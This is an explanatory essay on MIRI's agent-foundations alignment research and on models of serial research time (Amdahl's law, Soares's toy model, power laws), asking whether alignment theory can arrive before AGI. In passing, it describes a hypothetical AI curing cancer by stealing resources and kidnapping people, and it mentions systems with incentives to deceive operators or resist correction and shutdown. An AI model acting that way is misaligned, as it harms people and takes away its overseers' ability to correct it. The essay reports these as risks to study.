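# Serial research time, shortening AI timelines, and whether foundational alignment theory can arrive in time

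## What is foundational alignment theory, and who set out to build it?

Foundational alignment theory would be a basic account of minds, goals and optimization (steering events toward a target) from which engineers could derive ways to make a powerful AI system do what its developers intend. Nobody has produced such a theory yet, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent years looking for one. Its leaders came to believe that the search would take decades, that hiring could not shorten it much, and that AI able to match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work would arrive first.

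That kind of AI is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive, so people with short timelines expect it soon. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Rice and Manheim (2022) give a strict version of this standard in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, where they write that highly capable systems should produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want".

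It is harder to make a system do only what its makers intend. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein imagine a vastly capable system that is asked to cure cancer and does so by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Making the system intelligent enough to work out what its makers meant would not fix this. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives.

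### The people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to an update on the institute's mission and strategy (MIRI, 2024), the founders at first hoped to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into this assumption, decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 turned the institute toward what he called "the Friendly AI problem", now called alignment.

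Soares co-wrote MIRI's 2014 research agenda, was its executive director when it changed course in 2020, and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller on why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that Soares no longer saves for retirement because he thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction within the next decade.

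### Aiming at the Moon before Newton

MIRI's best-known explanation of its theoretical work is *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky set in a world that has aircraft but neither Newtonian mechanics nor calculus. Alfonso, a skeptic, assumes that a pilot can point a craft at the Moon, go up, and steer as needed. Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", thinks that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not end up there, and that nobody alive can plot a path that would reach it.

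Her institute therefore studies how to fire an ideal cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. The question looks useless, and Beth knows that no one will reach the Moon by cannon. But she reasons that anyone who could plot a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so failing at it exposes a gap in understanding that better fins will not fix. Alfonso suspects her of wanting mathematical certainty about a messy world. She answers that no theorem will tell her where a real rocket lands, and that she is trying to raise the chance of success from roughly zero.

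Another MIRI post, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, uses the same mission to distinguish alignment from two related problems. Safety engineering is getting off the ground without an explosion, target selection is choosing the landing site, and alignment is the technical work of reaching that site. Under this division, a theory of alignment would not settle whose values an AI system should serve.

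The story is better at explaining what MIRI was looking for than at justifying the search. Readers already know that spaceflight rests on a deep theory, but whether AI has an equivalent is in dispute. Alfonso's plan of steering along the way is also reasonable for any machine that its makers can correct. Beth replies that steering fins may stop working high up, where a rocket already off course cannot turn around. The matching claim about AI is that developers lose the power to correct a system once it is capable enough, and that claim needs an argument from outside the dialogue.

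*An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a different limit. Newtonian mechanics would have been useful for reaching the Moon but nowhere near sufficient, since many of the other problems were at least as hard as the theory. If AI is similar, a theory that arrives on the same day as AGI would be too late, because the engineering that depends on it would not have started.

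### Deconfusion

MIRI called its goal deconfusion, meaning the replacement of muddled concepts with ones that support correct reasoning. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gives the example of infinity. At ten he could not see how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, or what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused too. At twenty he had no such trouble because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and others had labored to produce, not because he was a greater mathematician than those of 1700.

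So once somebody achieves deconfusion, it passes from person to person. Soares tells the history of electromagnetism the same way. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of phenomena by following an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and invented the language that expressed it in three lines. Soares says a field can build properly and quickly only after such a step.

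He thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. As evidence, he said that if pressed to explain either word, he would have to take care not to talk nonsense. This is fair evidence that the concepts are poor, but weaker evidence that engineers need better ones. Soares expected solutions to MIRI's problems to give future developers of AGI "an unobstructed view of the problem", not to tell them directly how to build a safe one.

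How much would the theory have to deliver, then? Supporters have given different answers, and Rice and Manheim sort them into four:

- **Incidental utility:** the research teaches something of use to AI safety, with no claim that safety depends on it.
- **Deconfusion:** without clearer concepts of agency there is no hope of aligning advanced AI, though the concepts need not add up to an exact theory.
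- **Precise specification:** researchers need a theory exact enough to build at least one advanced AI system that they understand.
- **Prediction:** researchers need a theory exact enough to foresee roughly what any AI system will do, whatever its design.

Rice and Manheim use logical notation to distinguish precise specification from prediction. They write *P*(*x*) to mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system *x* will act. Precise specification requires that *P*(*x*) hold for some *x*, while prediction requires it for every *x*. The difference matters in practice because a theory of one well-understood design protects nobody if the first AGI comes from a company using another. Someone who believes only in incidental utility has no reason to despair if the theory is late.

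### The 2014 agenda

MIRI gave its program a definite shape in the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The research it set out, mathematical work on idealized reasoning and decision-making, goes by the name agent foundations. It has six topics:

- **Realistic world-models:** how a system should learn about a world that contains the system itself.
- **Decision theory:** what makes one available action the best, including when other agents can predict the choice or run the same program.
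- **Logical uncertainty:** how to reason about consequences that follow from what one knows but that one has not had time to work out.
- **Vingean reflection** (after the writer Vernor Vinge): how a system can trust a successor smarter than itself, whose moves it cannot compute in advance.
- **Error tolerance:** how to design a system that has no incentive to deceive its operators or to resist correction and shutdown.
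- **Value specification:** how a system could learn what its operators value, given that nobody can write it all down.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), for example, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues constructed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and refines them over time. No efficient betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit against these probabilities. The researchers judged the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

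Tests on real systems are not a substitute for theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by trial and selection, to make an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design. A smarter search will find stranger shortcuts, and good behavior in the laboratory gives little assurance about situations no one thought to test.

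They used chess to illustrate the kind of understanding they wanted. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe made a fairly sophisticated argument that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to search the tree of all possible continuations by working backward from the end of the game. No computer can search the full tree, but it defines the problem that practical shortcuts approximate, which gives programmers grounds for trusting one shortcut over another. The agenda aimed to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for computer chess.

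### Philosophy, then mathematics, then engineering

The year before the agenda appeared, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, described the order in which he expected the work to go. His MIRI post *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) takes the study of causality as its model. Nearly all the time in that case went into the philosophy, as philosophers asked for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought it impossible, or possible only by experiment, while others refined ideas such as probability and correlation. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that the mathematics of probabilistic graphical models, which represent variables and the dependencies among them, sometimes lets a researcher infer causes from data without any experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds.

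Muehlhauser placed each sub-problem of alignment somewhere on the same path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example of this danger was Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the evidence and favors the simpler ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had declared that it solved the problem of learning from experience, but it did not fully do so, for reasons Muehlhauser called relatively subtle. Soares and Fallenstein describe one gap. Solomonoff's predictor observes its world from outside, receiving one bit at a time, whereas any real machine is part of its world.

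An omission like that is hard to catch because a definition that misses part of an idea can look finished, and there may be no visible failure to prompt a search for the mistake. Muehlhauser feared that such mistakes could be fatal in the first self-improving AGI. He called the task "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The step need not always take centuries. Muehlhauser also reports that Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI workshops had apparently put most of Douglas Hofstadter's philosophical idea of "superrationality" into mathematics. The idea is that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. It is a much smaller idea than causality, let alone agency.

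### MIRI's changes of course

MIRI has spent less time on the theory than its age suggests. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. The fuller history in its 2024 update is more varied:

| Years | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Hastening smarter-than-human AI |
| About 2003 to 2006 | First work on alignment, as "Friendly AI" |
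| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities around existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Agent foundations, and support for the young alignment field elsewhere |
| 2017 to 2020 | A new, engineering-heavy set of research directions |
| 2021 to 2022 | Search for better plans; essays setting out MIRI's views |
| 2023 onward | Policy and communications first, research after them |

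The 2017 research directions were a separate program from agent foundations, which continued alongside them. Staff on the 2017 program wrote software to test their intuitions and looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. MIRI kept most of this work unpublished. It stopped making the program its main effort in December 2020, when *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the program had "largely failed".

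Policy and communications still come first at MIRI. Its updates page for 2026 features a memo on China's statements about AI governance and a news channel called AI StopWatch. In September, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the book's anniversary with a giveaway of 1,000 electronic copies.

MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations for about four years, and on foundational research of some kind for about eight. Anyone who judges the speed of such work by MIRI's experience is relying on a short record from a small group.

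### The argument that the theory will be late

MIRI did not begin with the belief that time would run out. The 2014 agenda took smarter-than-human AI to be probably decades away. In 2018 Soares still thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion before anyone built AGI. By its 2024 update, MIRI considered it "very unlikely" that the alignment field could make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Applied to the foundational theory, the case for that pessimism has four premises and a conclusion:

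1. Aligning AGI requires a foundational theory of alignment.
2. The theory needs decades of serial research time, meaning calendar time that the work takes because each step depends on the one before.
3. Neither additional people nor AI systems can compress those decades enough.
4. AGI will arrive sooner than that.
5. Therefore the theory will come too late to align the first AGI.

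## What does it mean to say that research needs serial time?

The second premise is about calendar years, not labor. A person-year is the work one person does in a year, so ten people can finish ten person-years of work in one calendar year if they can divide it up. Work is parallel when many people can do it at once without waiting for each other, and serial when each step depends on the result of the step before. For example, two people can proofread different halves of a book at the same time, but they can't start on a chapter until its author has written it.

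Serial work limits how much money can speed up research. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when AGI is within reach of a crash program, gives two reasons why investment may not help. Some sub-problems must be solved in a fixed order, and some inherently take a long time, such as training a machine in real time in the physical world.

### The longest chain

Computer scientists have an exact version of the idea, because a program running on many processors has the same trouble as a project with many staff. The computer scientist Charles Leiserson, in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, draws a program as a network of instructions, with an arrow from one instruction to another wherever the second must wait for the first. He then defines two quantities. The work is the total time for all the instructions, and the span is the time along the longest chain of arrows. Two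 limits follow for any number of processors *P*:

- running time ≥ work ÷ *P*, because each processor does one thing at a time;
- running time ≥ span, because no processor can start an instruction before its inputs exist.

Leiserson's example has 18 instructions of equal length, and the longest chain of dependent instructions contains nine. The greatest possible speed-up is the work (18) divided by the span (9), which is 2. Leiserson admits that the network of instructions looks as if it should allow more.

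In research, people take the place of processors, and the span is measured in years. A project whose longest chain of dependent steps takes 25 years needs at least 25 years, whether it employs 40 people or 40,000.

### Soares's toy model

Soares put numbers on this in a 2022 note about differential technological development, the idea of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. He was answering researchers who knew that their work made AI more powerful but thought it worthwhile because it advanced alignment even more. His model supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

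- 900 person-years come in independent pieces of five years each, which makes 180 pieces;
- 100 person-years come in four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish one of these any faster.

The four long pieces do not depend on each other, so they can all start on the first day. Forty people could then finish in 25 years, with four taking the long pieces and the other 36 each doing five short pieces, one after another (36 × 25 = 900). Twenty people would need 50 years. But 4,000 people would still need 25 years. Four would work on the long pieces, 180 would finish all the short ones in the first five years, and the other 3,816 would have nothing useful to do.

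Now suppose that AGI is 26 years away, so that forty people would finish the research with a year to spare. Suppose also that they could have all 900 parallel person-years done at once, but only if AGI arrived two years sooner. This would save most of the labor, but Soares calls the loss of those two years "a death sentence", because each of the long pieces would still be a year short when AGI arrived. The field would have completed 996 of its 1,000 person-years and would have no way to align the AGI.

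The result depends on the field having enough people that labor isn't the bottleneck. If it has 20 people instead of 40, and AGI is 30 years away, they complete 600 person-years of work without the trade and fail. With the same trade, they have 28 years to do only the four long pieces, and they succeed. So the model supports a rule against trading time for labor only when the field already has enough people that its longest chain of work is what limits progress, or when the trade would push the deadline below 25 years.

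### Amdahl's law

The best-known limit of this kind predates Soares's by half a century. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against computers built from many processors. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were data management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. If a fifth of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than five times as fast, so housekeeping alone would limit the gain to between five and seven times.

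Amdahl's paper contained no equations. John Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that now carries Amdahl's name. If a share *s* of the job is serial and *N* processors divide the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*).

If 10 percent of the work must be done serially, ten workers are 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred are 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand are 9.9 times as fast, but the speedup never reaches ten, however many workers are added.

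The four long pieces in Soares's model, each taking 25 years, account for 100 of its 1,000 person-years, but they run side by side. The greatest speed-up is therefore 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40, which corresponds to a serial share of 2.5 percent. The serial share would be 10 percent only if the four pieces had to follow one another, and the project would then need a century. Leiserson treats Amdahl's law as a special case of the limit set by the span. Few research programs split neatly into one serial part and one parallel part, and Leiserson notes that the same is true of computer programs.

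Gustafson himself was arguing against Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, he and his colleagues had three programs with serial shares between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. The formula limits such programs to a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but they measured 1,016 to 1,021. The figures differ because Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem, whereas people who get a bigger machine usually give it a bigger problem, such as a simulation on a finer grid. The parallel part then grows with the machine, while the serial part hardly changes. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to work that people do with AI agents, interprets Gustafson's point as being about solving more routine problems in the same time, not solving a fixed problem faster.

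A larger field could settle many more questions in 25 years, but it would not sooner settle a question that needs 25 years of serial work. Adding researchers is therefore little help to anyone who needs one particular theory by a certain date.

### Effort raised to a power

Economists who study growth describe research differently. Charles Jones and John Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use an equation whose core is

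rate of discovery = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*,

where *R* is research effort, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* allows old ideas to make new ones easier to find, or harder once researchers have used up the easy ones. The exponent *λ* is at most one. When it equals one, doubling the effort doubles the speed. Below one, doubling the effort brings less than that, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Jones and Williams call this the "stepping on toes effect". It can be accidental, as when two people independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or deliberate, as in a patent race. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the same exponent into a model of AI research and calls it a "parallelization penalty".

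Under the equation, if effort stays constant over a project, the time needed to get from one level of knowledge to another is inversely proportional to *R*^*λ*, whatever the value of *φ*. With *λ* at 0.5, ten times as many people work about 3.2 times as fast, so a 50-year project takes about 16 years. With *λ* at 0.75, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses in its estimates of technological progress, the same increase in people would shorten the project to about nine years.

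The table starts all three models from a team that would need 50 years, which in Soares's model means 20 people.

| Size of team | Soares's toy model | Amdahl's law, 10% serial | Power law, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 50 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| 2 times | 25 years | 27.5 years | 35 years |
| 10 times | 25 years | 9.5 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 25 years | 5.5 years | 5 years |
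| 10,000 times | 25 years | 5 years | 6 months |

Of the three models, Soares's predicts the shortest time if the team doubles. It predicts the longest only if the team grows further, because it then reaches a minimum time that no amount of hiring can reduce. Amdahl's law also has a minimum, which is five years in this example. The power law has none, so each additional researcher helps less than the last, but the total time keeps falling toward zero.

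Whether hiring could ever be enough therefore depends on whether research time has a floor or only diminishing returns. Suppose AGI is 24 years away. With a floor at 25 years, a team of any size fails. Under the power law with an exponent of 0.5, the team needs to grow a little more than fourfold, and the remaining questions are whether that many capable people exist and what they would cost. The third premise includes the claim that additional people cannot compress the decades enough. This claim follows directly if the floor lies beyond the arrival of AGI, but under a power law it needs evidence about the exponent and the supply of researchers.

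### What it takes to produce a floor

Taken literally, the power law has the absurd implication that enough researchers could finish any project in an arbitrarily short time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, objects to the standard growth models on this ground in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

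Trammell proposes that two things limit research, and that whichever is scarcer sets the pace. One is the quantity of researchers and equipment. The other is "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could use it to test many changes at once. On this view, there is a minimum time that research takes at any given moment, but better tools can reduce it. Trammell also thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually been the more important limit, and that economists have barely studied parallelization technology.

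*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with an intermediate possibility, in which a growing workforce takes the easily divided tasks first and leaves less for each additional researcher to do. In one version, the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would then raise the speed by only a third, although the speed would still have no upper limit.

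Research does not have a floor just because every result depends on the last. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models a community of *N* researchers who act at random moments. On each turn, a researcher who has fallen behind catches up with the newest result, while one who is up to date makes the next discovery, which leaves everyone else behind.

Just after a discovery, only the discoverer is up to date, so the next person to act has a 1 in *N* chance of making another. Each time somebody catches up, the chance rises by another 1 in *N*. The same calculation solves the birthday problem, which asks how many people must enter a room before two of them share a birthday. It gives an average of about √(π*N*/2) turns per discovery. The community takes *N* turns per unit of time, so it makes about √(2*N*/π) discoveries per unit of time, which means that a hundred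 times as many researchers make discoveries ten times as fast.

The model therefore yields an exponent of 0.5 from a perfectly serial chain, but it puts no floor on how long the chain takes. Its random timing allows a discovery to come at any moment, even immediately after the last one, so adding people at the front shortens the wait for the first success without limit. There would be a floor only if some steps took a minimum time no matter how many people attempted them. More researchers should shorten a step that is mostly waiting for a lucky idea, but they will not shorten one in which a single person has to spend years absorbing and rebuilding a subject before the idea becomes thinkable.

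### Where the 25 years come from

The main weakness of Soares's model is that its 25-year minimum comes directly from his assumption that four pieces of research take 25 years each and cannot go faster. He had grounds for that figure in the history of mathematics and physics, and even considered it rather fast, but the model itself gives no reason to believe it. Soares presented the model only as a simplification. He wrote that his real view of research was "more complex than this toy picture", although he did expect serial time to be a key resource for alignment.

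A programmer can measure the span of an existing program, but nobody can map the dependencies of an undiscovered theory. The length of the longest chain also depends on the method. Adding 1,000 numbers with a running total takes 999 additions in a row, but a group that adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, needs only ten rounds. Course notes from the University of Washington give the general rule that, with unlimited processors, the time grows only as the logarithm of the length of the list. Someone who had only seen running totals would wrongly conclude that addition is inherently serial. Past theories are limited evidence for the same reason, since we can see how long one route took but not whether a shorter one existed.

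Readers of Soares's note also had trouble with the model. One was confused by the division into pieces, asked for a definition of "serial time", and restated the idea as three stages that must follow one another, each lasting at least five years, for a minimum of 15. This reader attributed the minimum to diminishing returns, because eventually newcomers can only join projects that others are already doing, without speeding them up. Diminishing returns alone don't create a minimum, since the power law has diminishing returns but no minimum time. A stage has a minimum length only if there is a limit to how much adding people can speed it up. That limit exists if newcomers eventually add nothing, as this reader supposed, or if their contributions shrink so quickly that the total speedup stays bounded, as under Amdahl's law.

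Another reader argued that serial work deserves priority only to the extent that somebody can identify it and assign people to it, and that parallel work may produce the knowledge needed to do so. This weakens Soares's advice but makes his forecast bleaker. The toy model assumes that four people start on the right four pieces on the first day. If AGI is 26 years away and the field spends its first two years working out which pieces those are, it won't finish in time.

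*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a 2023 question on LessWrong, assumes for the sake of discussion that serial theoretical work is the biggest bottleneck, and asks for techniques for doing it in parallel. The request would be contradictory if the floor on serial time were fixed, but it makes sense if Trammell is right that the floor depends on the tools and methods researchers have for dividing the work.

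## Why would alignment need more serial time than building AI?

An alignment theory that takes 25 years will arrive in time if AGI takes 30, so the argument from serial time depends on whether alignment research needs more serial time than capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful. If both consisted of equally long chains of steps, extra money and staff would speed them up equally, and a slow theory could still arrive before AGI.

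Under the growth economists' power law, adding researchers equally to both fields could leave alignment behind capabilities. Suppose that each kind of research would take its present staff 40 years, but that the exponent on effort is 0.75 for capabilities and only 0.25 for alignment. If both staffs double, capabilities research takes about 24 years and alignment research about 34, so alignment finishes about ten years later.

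An aligned AGI is still an AGI, so the shortest route to an aligned AGI must be at least as long as the shortest route to any AGI. But the definitions alone don't determine whether the difference is decades or a few weeks.

### A question about economic growth

The claim that the difference is large grew out of a question Yudkowsky (2013) raised in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, which was whether slower growth might be good news ("FAI" is short for Friendly AI, his name at the time for aligned AI). He still thought growth was good in any future of steady technological progress, but he expected the long-term future to depend on a race between aligned and unaligned AI. He thought aligned AI would most likely lose that race by running short of "serial research depth", because its builders would need a theory of how a system can keep improving itself without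 losing its goals.

He thought aligned AI was a mathematical problem that would be solved through insight. People building AI without regard to alignment could "more easily cobble together lots of pieces", and would gain more from raw computing power. Economic growth provides more researchers and computers for both kinds of work, so it should help unaligned AI more. He would have preferred unaligned AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

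Yudkowsky wasn't proposing to slow the economy, which he expected to be risky and to achieve very little. In the discussion under the post, he suggested that a better question would be whether the world would be better or worse placed if it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. It would have the same computers, but people would have had ten fewer years to think.

He gave the asymmetry as his impression and offered little evidence for it. One reader found the case for a serial limit stronger for Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computer components, than for alignment. Chip research already had all the money it could use, so it had probably exhausted the gains from adding researchers, while hardly anyone was funding alignment research. If AGI depends on better chips, capabilities research also requires a long series of steps that must happen in order.

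The cryptographer Wei Dai thought economic growth was bad news for a reason that doesn't depend on serial work. Suppose unaligned AI takes 1,000 units of work and aligned AI takes 2,000, while the world does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Without growth, unaligned AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives in about 35. The work on aligned AI is only a twentieth finished in both cases, but growth leaves less time for something to change the ratio between the two efforts.

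Recruitment could fix the shortage in Dai's example. Twenty times as many alignment researchers would finish their 2,000 units in the 100 years available without growth. If alignment instead requires a long chain of insights that each depend on earlier ones, the larger group might not finish any sooner than the original few.

### One doubtful claim or five?

Paul Christiano, who later worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI, thought the whole case multiplied too many doubtful claims. He counted five, said he couldn't see how anyone could give any of them more than even odds, and put the chance of all five at under 1 percent. Yudkowsky answered them one at a time:

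| Claim, as Christiano put it | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether AI is aligned matters most for future welfare | Odds of 5:1 to 10:1 in favor |
| AGI will come quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Irrelevant, since even 80 years would not make him relax |
| The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | Odds of 2:1 to 4:1, jointly with the next claim |
| Such a theory is harder than unaligned AI mainly because of its serial depth | Part of the claim above |
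| One percent more economic activity this year has a real effect on how parallel AI work is | 10:1 or better, given the first claim |

Yudkowsky's odds multiply to a probability of between 50 and 66 percent for the story. He accused Christiano of an "unpacking fallacy", in which breaking one route to an event into many steps can make the event look impossible, even one that has already happened, such as the Moon landing. Some of the steps turn out to be unnecessary, the list omits other routes, and later steps become more likely once the earlier ones have happened.

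Luke Muehlhauser asked another reader, Chris Hallquist, to look for psychological research on this. Hallquist found a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in which people gave a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes". That effect comes from listing alternatives, whereas Yudkowsky was complaining about lists of requirements. As another reader said, such results show that people are inconsistent, but not which way of asking is better.

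Christiano denied that there was any fallacy. A detailed causal story is improbable in the same way as any particular lottery number, including the one that wins. The story can also fail in many ways, so denying it doesn't require a chain of doubtful steps. For instance, there might be two approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well and the other badly, with no theory separating them. He compared the argument to claiming that putting more people to work on a dam makes it less safe, because somebody will stumble on an ad hoc way to build it before anyone understands it.

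His objection weakens the conclusion about growth more than MIRI's argument about time. He estimated that a 1 percent rise in productivity would make the future only 0.00002 percent worse by this route, and that a lower risk of war would easily outweigh that. MIRI's argument doesn't need the fifth claim, since the theory can be late however fast the economy grows, but it does need the third and fourth. Yudkowsky himself called that pair the main weak point, and his odds imply a chance of between a fifth and a third that the pair is false.

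### Does growth give each researcher more time?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, granted all of Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth is more like slowing time down than speeding it up, the opposite of his view. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence work that several would have shared. For example, an AI researcher with a self-driving car has more hours for research before retiring and being replaced by someone who has to learn the field from the beginning.

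Grace's argument assumes that growth leaves the number of AI researchers about the same, while Yudkowsky expected a richer planet to have more of them. It also assumes that growth helps thinking as much as it helps everything else. Grace acknowledged that growth would be a problem if it sped up other things but not people's ability to think and prepare, though she didn't think this was obviously the case. A self-driving car saves a theorist an hour a day, but cheaper computers might let a capabilities team run ten times as many experiments. And if part of the chain is waiting for a new generation of researchers to grow up, saving hours in the day doesn't shorten that wait.

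### Intelligence without a theory

Nate Soares made a better argument for the asymmetry in MIRI's 2018 update. He wrote that humanity doesn't seem to need coherent concepts of "optimization" or "aiming" to reach AGI, because evolution "had no model of what it was doing" and still produced human intelligence. It "hill-climbed", keeping small changes that worked a little better. Gradient descent also proceeds by small improvements, and people can use it without knowing why the result works.

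Evolution produced human intelligence by selecting for genes that spread, yet people use contraceptives and pursue other goals that don't spread their genes. If training works the same way, developers could build a highly capable system by trial and error but would need theory to learn how to choose its goals.

The example of evolution is better evidence about the role of theory than about the time required. Evolution took an immense number of successive generations, so it doesn't show that the work can be done quickly or in parallel. Engineers can run trial and error far faster, but how much faster depends on computing power and can't be inferred from evolution. Unlike evolution, developers can also examine a system and retrain it when its goals look wrong. Soares doubted that this would be enough, because he expected an AGI built on principles like those of 2018's systems to be too opaque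 to align in practice.

### From watching systems to finding concepts

In the 2022 note that contains his toy model, Soares arranged alignment research on a spectrum from parallel to serial. He put "AI psychologizing" at the parallel end. Many researchers could divide up the study of one mind if developers could build minds that people can understand and had good tools for seeing inside them, though Soares doubted that the field would get that far. The serial end is work that requires a theoretical understanding of minds and optimization, or the right concepts for thinking about them.

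Much current work falls between the two, and his rule of thumb was that research is easier to do in parallel the closer it stays to observing how existing systems behave. Conceptual work is slower because, in the worst case, a field must train a new generation of researchers in a half-right framework before it has people who know the framework well enough to see its flaws and are young enough to invent another.

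The rule doesn't always give a clear answer. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, looks parallel because many people can examine different parts of a network at once. But a reader of the note argued that some of it has to happen in order, since somebody had to work out how to interpret transformers, the design behind today's language models, before others could build on the method.

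Another reader objected that Soares had drawn all his examples from mathematics and theory, which are perhaps the most serial human activities, whereas engineering speeds up enormously in wartime. The reply was that the examples came from theory because alignment is still at an early point on Muehlhauser's path from philosophy to engineering. Once somebody invents a framework, many engineers can divide up the work of applying and improving it.

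This exchange makes the asymmetry easier to defend but also less permanent, because it now depends only on the two fields being at different stages, not on alignment being mathematical by nature. Capabilities researchers have a method that improves with more staff and computers, while alignment researchers are still looking for one. If AGI also turned out to need a missing idea, capabilities research would have to wait for it too.

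### Building the system in order to study it

Many people who do capabilities research say that it helps alignment. Soares replied in 2022 with an invented conversation, based on real ones, between himself and an unusually conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher argues that alignment is hard partly because there is no artificial mind to study, and proposes to build AI until it is almost dangerous and then stop. Soares doubts the pause would last, because other teams would make the same discoveries, the field publishes most of its important ideas, thieves could steal the rest, and excited people would persuade themselves that it was safe to go on.

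The researcher concedes that few calendar years may remain at that point, but expects them to contain far more person-years of alignment work, because the danger would be obvious, the best minds would take an interest, and there would be money in solving alignment. Soares answers that this assumes alignment needs little serial work. If researchers have to replace the field's basic concepts three times before they can understand the problem clearly, they will struggle to do so in five years, however many of them there are. He expected "a handful of years if we're lucky" after the first rudimentary AGI.

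He therefore rejected the argument that a project is worthwhile if it advances alignment more than capabilities, because the alignment work it speeds up can usually be done in parallel and so isn't the bottleneck. He was fairly confident that a large share of the people at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory who justified capabilities work this way were doing more harm than good. He viewed theory in the style of agent foundations more favorably, even though it might also advance capabilities, provided that researchers didn't publish large advances likely to bring AGI closer.

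One reader asked whether capabilities research also has serial and parallel parts. If it does, only progress on its longest serial chain brings AGI closer, so a researcher who helps with the parallel parts of both alignment and capabilities shortens the time left by little or nothing. The same reader guessed that Soares would reply that AGI needs few, if any, more years of serial work. Soares's warning is strongest if that is true and the date of AGI depends mainly on how much labor and computing power people put in.

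Withdrawing from capabilities research also has drawbacks. Another commenter guessed that if a fifth of all capabilities researchers left to work on alignment, this would slow AI by only 5 to 10 percent, because each additional researcher contributes less than the last and computing power drives about half of progress. The researchers who stayed would be the ones who weren't worried, so when AGI came near, nobody at the laboratories would be left to tell their colleagues to take the danger seriously.

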